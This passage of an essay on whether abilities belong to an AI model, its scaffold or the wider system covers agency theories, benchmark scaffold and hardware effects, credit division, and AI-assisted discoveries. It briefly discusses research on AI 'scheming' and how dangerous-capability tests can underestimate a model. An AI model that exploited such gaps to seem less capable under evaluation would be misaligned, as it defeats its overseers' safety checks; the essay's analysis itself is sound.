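Harding and Sharadin can exclude a scaffold that puts the answer in the prompt, because the model's output would be directed at copying. They would have more trouble excluding a scaffold that breaks a difficult job into twenty easy questions, each of which the model answers properly. Their best answer may be that the model's outputs are directed at the easy questions, so the ability it has here is to answer those questions. The ability to do the whole job would then belong to the larger system that includes the model.

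Removing a model's supports is one way to find out how much the model itself contributes. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) compares two imagined systems that both score 80 per cent at retrieving facts. Without their supports, one falls to 20 per cent and the other only to 65. The system that falls to 65 already had the ability, and its supports added to it, whereas the other system's supports made up for an ability it lacked.

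*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does the reverse by supplying the earlier steps of a task. It calls a model's success rate without this help its "natural capability", and its success rate when given the correct earlier steps its "intrinsic capability". For example, a tester could tell the model which function contains Priya's bug and see whether it can write the repair. If the model repairs nine bugs in ten when told where they are, but three in ten when it has to find them, its weakness is in finding them. This comparison shows which part of the job needs help, but not whether the helper shares in the ability.

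The portability test suggests that the ability to write the fix belongs to the model, because the same model could write those four lines in another company's scaffold, while a much weaker model would fail in this one. In this respect the model is like the sister who practised the piano, and the scaffold is like the piano. But the model cannot save the file without a scaffold of some kind.

### What could work as a will

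A volitional defence requires something in the system that works as a will. If nothing does, the system has powers on the usual definition, as steel has the power to bear a load, but no abilities. Harding and Sharadin stay neutral about this and call models "non-agents" for convenience.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) write that agency comes in degrees. They list seven capacities that contribute to it: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and acting without outside control. Even a robot vacuum cleaner has some of them. They say that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, but the agents form their own subgoals and plans. For example, Priya decides that the bug should be fixed, but she doesn't tell Codex to run the tests before editing anything.

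Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to wanting anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews theories of belief and desire and finds that almost all of them suggest language agents can have both. On one popular theory, wanting something is just being disposed to act in suitable ways. Codex would then want the tests to pass if it tends to keep editing until they do.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is more sceptical. It criticises experiments on AI "scheming" for describing behaviour as intentional when the findings don't justify it, and it doubts that a system without an identity of its own can pretend. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) suggests a practical test of whether we have good explanatory reasons to see the system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives.

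How a system got its powers may also matter. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, argue that agents acquire abilities by practising and responding to feedback, whereas a glass is fragile without any such learning. They conclude that systems that follow programmed logical rules have only dispositions like fragility. In their view, systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, can have abilities of a "blended" kind that differs from human habits and skills. A model that learned to program through rewards for working code would plausibly have such abilities, but a linter wouldn't, because it follows programmed rules.

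If there is a will in Codex, it may not be in the model alone. The model's trained parameters stay the same throughout Priya's job, but the scaffold updates a record of her request, the edits so far and the failed tests, and sends it to the model at each step. Without this record, nothing would connect the third edit with the first. So the best candidate for something that pursues a goal for half an hour is the model together with its record, much as Otto may include his notebook.

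The outcome also depends on what Priya wants. If she had asked for a different change, Codex would normally have made that one. So she has an ability of her own, which is to fix the bug using Codex. Harding and Sharadin distinguish this kind of ability from the model's, and point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software using a model that couldn't create it by itself. Priya's manager, who has never written code, might also be able to get the bug fixed with Codex, but he still can't program, just as Marta can't speak Japanese.

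### Joint abilities and the whole deployment

On Collins's definition, a model, a linter and a testing program can't have a joint ability, and neither can Ana, her driver and the ramp. Priya and Codex might have one if Codex is an agent. Albertzart would also require them to share a goal and respond to each other's intentions. When Codex stops to ask whether people should stay logged in on the device they are using, and Priya answers, they at least seem to be doing that.

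The running system might instead be a single agent made of parts that are not agents, as a person is made of organs. The ability would then belong to that one agent and wouldn't be joint. If two models work together, one writing code and the other checking it, there might be two agents inside a third. Chai and Railton allow for this, since they think an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency.

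On the radical view, the ability belongs to the whole deployment, or at least to none of its parts. The deployment includes Priya, the colleagues who wrote the tests, the people who run the data centre, and the thousands of strangers whose code the model learned from. They all contributed to the repair. Without the tests, for example, Codex would have had less evidence that its repair worked. But if Priya switched to a much weaker model and changed nothing else, the bug might stay unfixed, so the parts still differ in what they contribute.

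The radical view has one advantage here that it lacks in Ana's case, because it is less obvious where a coding agent starts and stops. Everyone could pick out Ana before the argument about her abilities began.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this difficulty is much more general. They approach agency from reinforcement learning and start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a further choice, and they call a set of such choices a *reference frame*. The table applies their four conditions to Codex.

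| Condition | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The model alone | The model, scaffold and tools |
| Source of action | The edit starts with the model's output | The edit starts with Priya's request |
| Goal | Fixing the bug | Continuing the text |
| Adaptation | A new plan after a failed test counts | Only a change in the model's parameters counts |

Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's observation that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. They also suggest that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and that a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need a principle about which goals count, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

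It seems harmless for an answer about ability to depend on where we draw the boundary. "The model can't save a file" and "Codex can save a file" are about different things, so both can be true. Once we say which thing and which action we mean, we can test whether that thing succeeds. Abel and colleagues expect a reply like this and answer that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone, because the other three conditions also depend on a frame.

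The best reply to the rest of the argument depends on how to choose a frame, which they leave open. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power might settle it, and if so, the choice is not arbitrary. Saying that Codex is directed at fixing the bug predicts that it will edit a different function if the fault moves and try something else if the first repair fails, whereas saying that the rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from its weight and the slope. Harding and Sharadin's test works this way. It rules out the description of the rock, but it won't always pick out a single frame, since "continuing the text" is also a true description of what the model does.

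Their conclusion is also about agency, and it applies to ability only if having an ability requires being an agent. Someone who accepts Harding and Sharadin's definition can agree that there is no frame-independent answer to whether Codex is an agent and still find out what it can do.

### Agency as something people grant

Abel and colleagues still treat agency as a feature of a system, but relative to a frame. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, deny that it is a property of any single system. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give one another, and that it makes no sense apart from accountability. On their view, an agent is something that others praise, blame, and give rights and duties to.

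Timaite and Castelle compare six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. Five of them define agency purely as a property of the individual and leave out accountability. The sixth is from Cristiano Castelfranchi, who thought autonomy was partly a relation to other agents. His agents could owe each other favours. Timaite and Castelle think that if it sounds absurd to give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return, the system isn't yet an agent in the full social sense.

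They also suspect that companies want the public to believe AI systems act by themselves, so that the companies can blame the "agent" when something goes wrong. They are wary of Latour's approach for the same reason, since treating objects as actors can hide the people responsible for them. So although they agree with the radical argument that agency doesn't belong to individuals, they disagree with how Latour distributes it among people and objects.

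One reply is that people grant or refuse this status because of what a system is like. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, and gives testable conditions for such commitment. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency as a profile of features such as goal-directedness, planning and acting for reasons. If either is right, a whole society could be wrong about whether something is an agent, as societies have often been wrong about who deserves blame.

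A system can have an ability without being accountable for how it is used. Suppose two companies use the same coding agent. One company's rules class it as a member of staff, and the other's class it as a text editor, but it repairs the same bugs in both places. The rules may affect who has to answer for a bad repair, but they don't affect whether the repair is correct. Crediting a system with an ability also doesn't excuse anyone. The ability to bite belongs to a guard dog, but its owner still has to answer for the bite. A company is usually more accountable when it knows what its product can do.

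But Timaite and Castelle's point about rights does matter for specific ability. Suppose Priya's company lets Codex edit her copy of the program but requires a person to approve each change before it reaches the website. Codex can write the repair but can't fix the website by itself, however good its model is. If the company dropped that rule, Codex would gain the specific ability to fix the website, even though its model hadn't changed.

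## How changing the tools changes what AI tests show

A company can change what Codex is able to do by changing a rule about approvals, and a better scaffold or a bigger computer can have a similar effect. Testers can measure these effects by giving one model the same tasks several times and changing only what surrounds it.

### The same model with different tools

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents do by typing commands. Only the computer's limits on memory and processing power changed across the six settings. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the resources the benchmark recommends and stopped any run that exceeded them. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher in the most generous setting, which had no limits.

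Increasing resources to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent of tasks. Success rates hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by only another 1.6 percentage points but successes rose by almost 4, so the agent was solving tasks that it couldn't solve before. In one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of standard tools. If the memory limit is tight, the computer runs out before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and don't need as much memory.

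A model that fails this way lacks the specific ability to do the task on that computer, but it may well have the general ability, like the tennis player without a racquet. How much the computer matters also depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, giving the computer five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each.

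Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changed the scaffold itself, running two models in three scaffolds each on 50 tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks. But the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. If degrees of ability depend partly on how long an action takes, as Gregory thinks they do in people, a scaffold can make an agent much less able to do a task that it still completes.

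The research group Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports larger effects on success. Switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems, makes a difference of up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. By contrast, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports no gain from the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When METR tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither Anthropic's Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex gave a longer *time horizon* than METR's default scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the estimated length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. ReAct, one of the scaffolds in the comparison, does little more than let the agent act, see the result and act again.

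These findings are compatible. METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, and a good violinist may sound much the same on two good violins. METR didn't compare any of the scaffolds with having no scaffold, so its results don't show that the scaffold contributes nothing.

Sometimes the added tool does part of the task itself. The biologist Luebbert and her team asked several research agents to retrieve genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build reliable datasets, but accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when the team added a program that retrieves sequences the same way every time. The agent still has to work out what to ask for, but the program does the retrieval. Just as Marta can't be credited with the interpreter's Japanese, the model can't be credited with the whole improvement.

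Changing how the work is organised can also help. *CodeTaste* tests whether agents can tidy up large programs without changing what the programs do. When GPT-5.2 was told only which general area to improve, it scored 7.9 per cent on a measure of how well its changes matched those of human developers. Adding a separate planning stage nearly doubled the score, to 15.1 per cent.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that the same scaffold can help some models a great deal and hinder others. In their data, scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance for a given price than models do. This makes it hard to compare models fairly. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety puts every model in one plain scaffold that offers a command line and no special tools. This gives every model the same conditions, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others.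 Harding and Sharadin would rather let each model work under its best conditions. Epoch AI warns that people who adjust the scaffold for each model may end up fitting it to the test.

### Separating the researcher from the coder

Another approach is to keep every part of a system the same except the one of interest. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses it to measure how well models design experiments and interpret the results, which it calls experimental research taste. Most tests of AI research measure this together with programming skill, so *TasteVal* splits the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model being tested, describes each experiment in words and never writes or runs the code. The Coder writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between two scores should come from the Researchers.

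There are eight tasks, all open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a model on. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks through the same Coder. They took the best human attempt at each task as the standard and compared models with it by a *compute multiplier*:

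compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach the same score

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3. At that rate, it would take about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably ahead of the best experts, but by an uncertain amount. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for a human run.

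Every Researcher, human or model, needed the Coder to finish a task. We can therefore compare how well the humans and models design experiments without first deciding who has the ability to finish the task. Similarly, Ana and a colleague could find out which of them is better at planning a journey, even though both need the same bus.

The split might have held the Researchers back, since they couldn't see the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as one agent. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through a separate Coder. This gives no evidence that the split hurt performance, but the estimate is too rough to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

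The multiplier still depends on this particular Coder. If the Coder often misunderstood its instructions, a Researcher with ordinary ideas and very clear prose might do better than one with good ideas and vague prose. The multiplier also depends on feedback. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so Researchers had to find their own way to tell whether they were making progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the falls could be due to chance, but real research seldom comes with a quick and reliable score.

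Jaffe and Sherburn also tried changing the Researcher's scaffold. The new version kept Opus 5.0 working during an experiment until the model had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent and it cost 53 per cent more, although the interval for the efficiency gain again includes no change. With this scaffold, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, and it searched the literature more widely. If the gain is real, it seems right to credit it to the model, because the scaffold only gave the model time to think.

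### Dividing sixty points

*TasteVal* compares Researchers but doesn't try to divide credit for a result between the Researcher and the Coder. Game theory has a standard way to do this, the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. We add the contributors one at a time, note how much each one improves the result, and average each contributor's improvement over every possible order.

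Suppose a model alone solves 20 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark, a scaffold alone solves none, and the two together solve 60 per cent.

| Order | Points the model adds | Points the scaffold adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 20 | 40 |
| Scaffold first | 60 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 20 |

If v stands for the percentage of tasks solved, the model's share is:

½ × v(model) + ½ × [v(both) − v(scaffold)] = ½ × 20 + ½ × (60 − 0) = 40

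The shares add up to 60, and they don't depend on which part we add first. But the scaffold can't solve any of the tasks by itself, even though its share is 20 points, and the model can't solve 40 per cent of them by itself. Both numbers are shares of a joint result, and neither corresponds to an ability that any part of the system has.

Two different systems could also produce the same table. In one, the scaffold only opens and saves files, and the model works out every repair. In the other, the scaffold breaks each hard task into easy questions, and the model answers those. The model gets 40 points both times, although in the second system it may not be able to work out a hard repair. To tell the two systems apart, we have to look at what each part does, as we did with Marta and her interpreter.

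The shares also depend on what we count as a contributor. If we count the electricity supply, without which nothing gets solved, there are three contributors and six possible orders. Averaging over them gives the model 23⅓ points, the electricity 23⅓ and the scaffold 13⅓. The electricity gets as much as the model because neither achieves anything without the other, yet nobody would say that it is equally good at programming. The same problem arose with gravity and the free kick. Before we can divide the credit, we have to decide what counts as a contributor and what is only an enabling condition, which was the original dispute.

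The numbers are still useful for other purposes. A company wondering whether its scaffold is worth the money may only need to know that removing it would lower the score by 40 points.

### An enzyme and a proof

Outside a benchmark, people usually can't rerun the work with one part removed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system that much of modern gene editing relies on.

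Zhang Mengran (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* ("AI agents independently discover an unknown enzyme system"), describes how AI agents and human scientists divided the work. It began with one prompt asking for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for 21 hours, narrowing nearly 200,000 enzymes down to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. While looking at the raw DNA beside one unusual enzyme, an agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats. It compared them with known families, searched the literature and passed the system on for people to review. Human scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. The system's function was still unknown at the end of September, when Bassi (2026) wrote about it in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*.

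One could credit this discovery to the agent that saw the repeats, to all 950 agents, to the model they ran on, or to the agents and the scientists together. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, which reports research carried out at Anthropic, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues credit language models "in an autonomous harness", meaning a model plus a scaffold. But they also trace how the agent noticed the repeats to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is about as close as anyone has come to evidence of a narrow ability in an AI system, because an exact copy of the model would have the same signals in any scaffold. However, this evidence is only about spotting repeats, and the agent also had to get to the right stretch of DNA in a survey of 1.9 billion protein clusters.

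People made some of the important choices. Yoon and colleagues picked reverse transcriptases as their test case. Zhang reports that Anthropic itself says the AI only retrieved data, screened candidates and organised hypotheses.

If the scientists' direction was as general as Anthropic says, the search shows that Claude can find an oddity from a general instruction. If they had instead steered the agents towards this stretch of DNA, the search would show only that Claude can recognise an oddity when it is nearby.

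On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the other achievement, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and described it as a joint effort with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. By Alpöge's account, they had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting. Alpöge guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and says that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge also admits to having little mastery of one area of mathematics that the proof uses.

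So Alpöge could not have produced this proof alone. It is harder to say whether Claude could have, because it didn't start from the bare conjecture. The Shapley method can't help, since using it requires knowing how far each would have got without the other. If Claude counts as an agent, though, this looks more like a joint ability than most of what Priya does with Codex. Alpöge and Claude had the same goal for weeks, and each built on what the other had done. On Albertzart's view, a joint ability is an ability to perform this sort of joint action. Collins would require only that each be able to do their part.

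That doubt doesn't apply to the proof itself. Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released it as 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run four checks on the proof, and all finished without errors. One used a second checking program, written independently of Lean's own. The checking programs, not Claude, produced the verdict, so it doesn't matter that an AI that helped write the proof also helped run the checks.

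Explaining the proof is another task. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, but the November draft still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it states in classical terms and doesn't prove outright. A mathematician who asks whether AI "can do" the Riemann hypothesis may mean finding a proof, checking one or making it understandable. Different combinations of people and programs have succeeded at each to different degrees.

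### What a safety test could miss

Who gets credit for a proof may matter little to anyone except its authors, but a company that tests for dangerous abilities in the wrong way could release a system it would otherwise have held back. AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they will watch for, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that these frameworks treat automating AI research as an important one to track. To find out whether its model could do this, a company has to decide which tools the model gets, how much computing power it can use, and how many copies of itself it can work with.

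Testing a model with poor tools can make it look safer than it is. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, computing environments and token limits for one coding benchmark, and retested key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that the models' performance improved significantly. The improvement came from the changes to the test, so anyone who had relied on the earlier scores would have underestimated models already in use.

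Testing a finished product has the opposite weakness, because it shows only what a customer can do with the model, scaffold and safeguards as sold. It doesn't show what a thief could do with the model alone, and on Harding and Sharadin's account a filter that blocks harmful answers leaves the model's general ability in place. It also can't show what the same model will do in a later scaffold. In a small example from *TasteVal*, the scaffold that kept Opus 5.0 thinking brought it statistically level with Opus 5.5, a newer model.

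A test's result can depend on the number of agents, which is easy to overlook. With 950 agents and 21 hours, the model found a new enzyme. A test that gave one agent an afternoon might well have found nothing, and the testers could have reported that the model lacked the ability. That failure would be good evidence about what one agent can do in an afternoon, but someone with enough money can buy more agents and more time.

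Testers can't try every setup, but they can report which one they used. Anthropic's engineers advise scepticism about gaps of less than 3 points between models on a leaderboard unless the setups are documented and match. The same caution applies when a model falls just below the level at which a company has promised extra precautions, because more memory or a different scaffold might have put it above that level.
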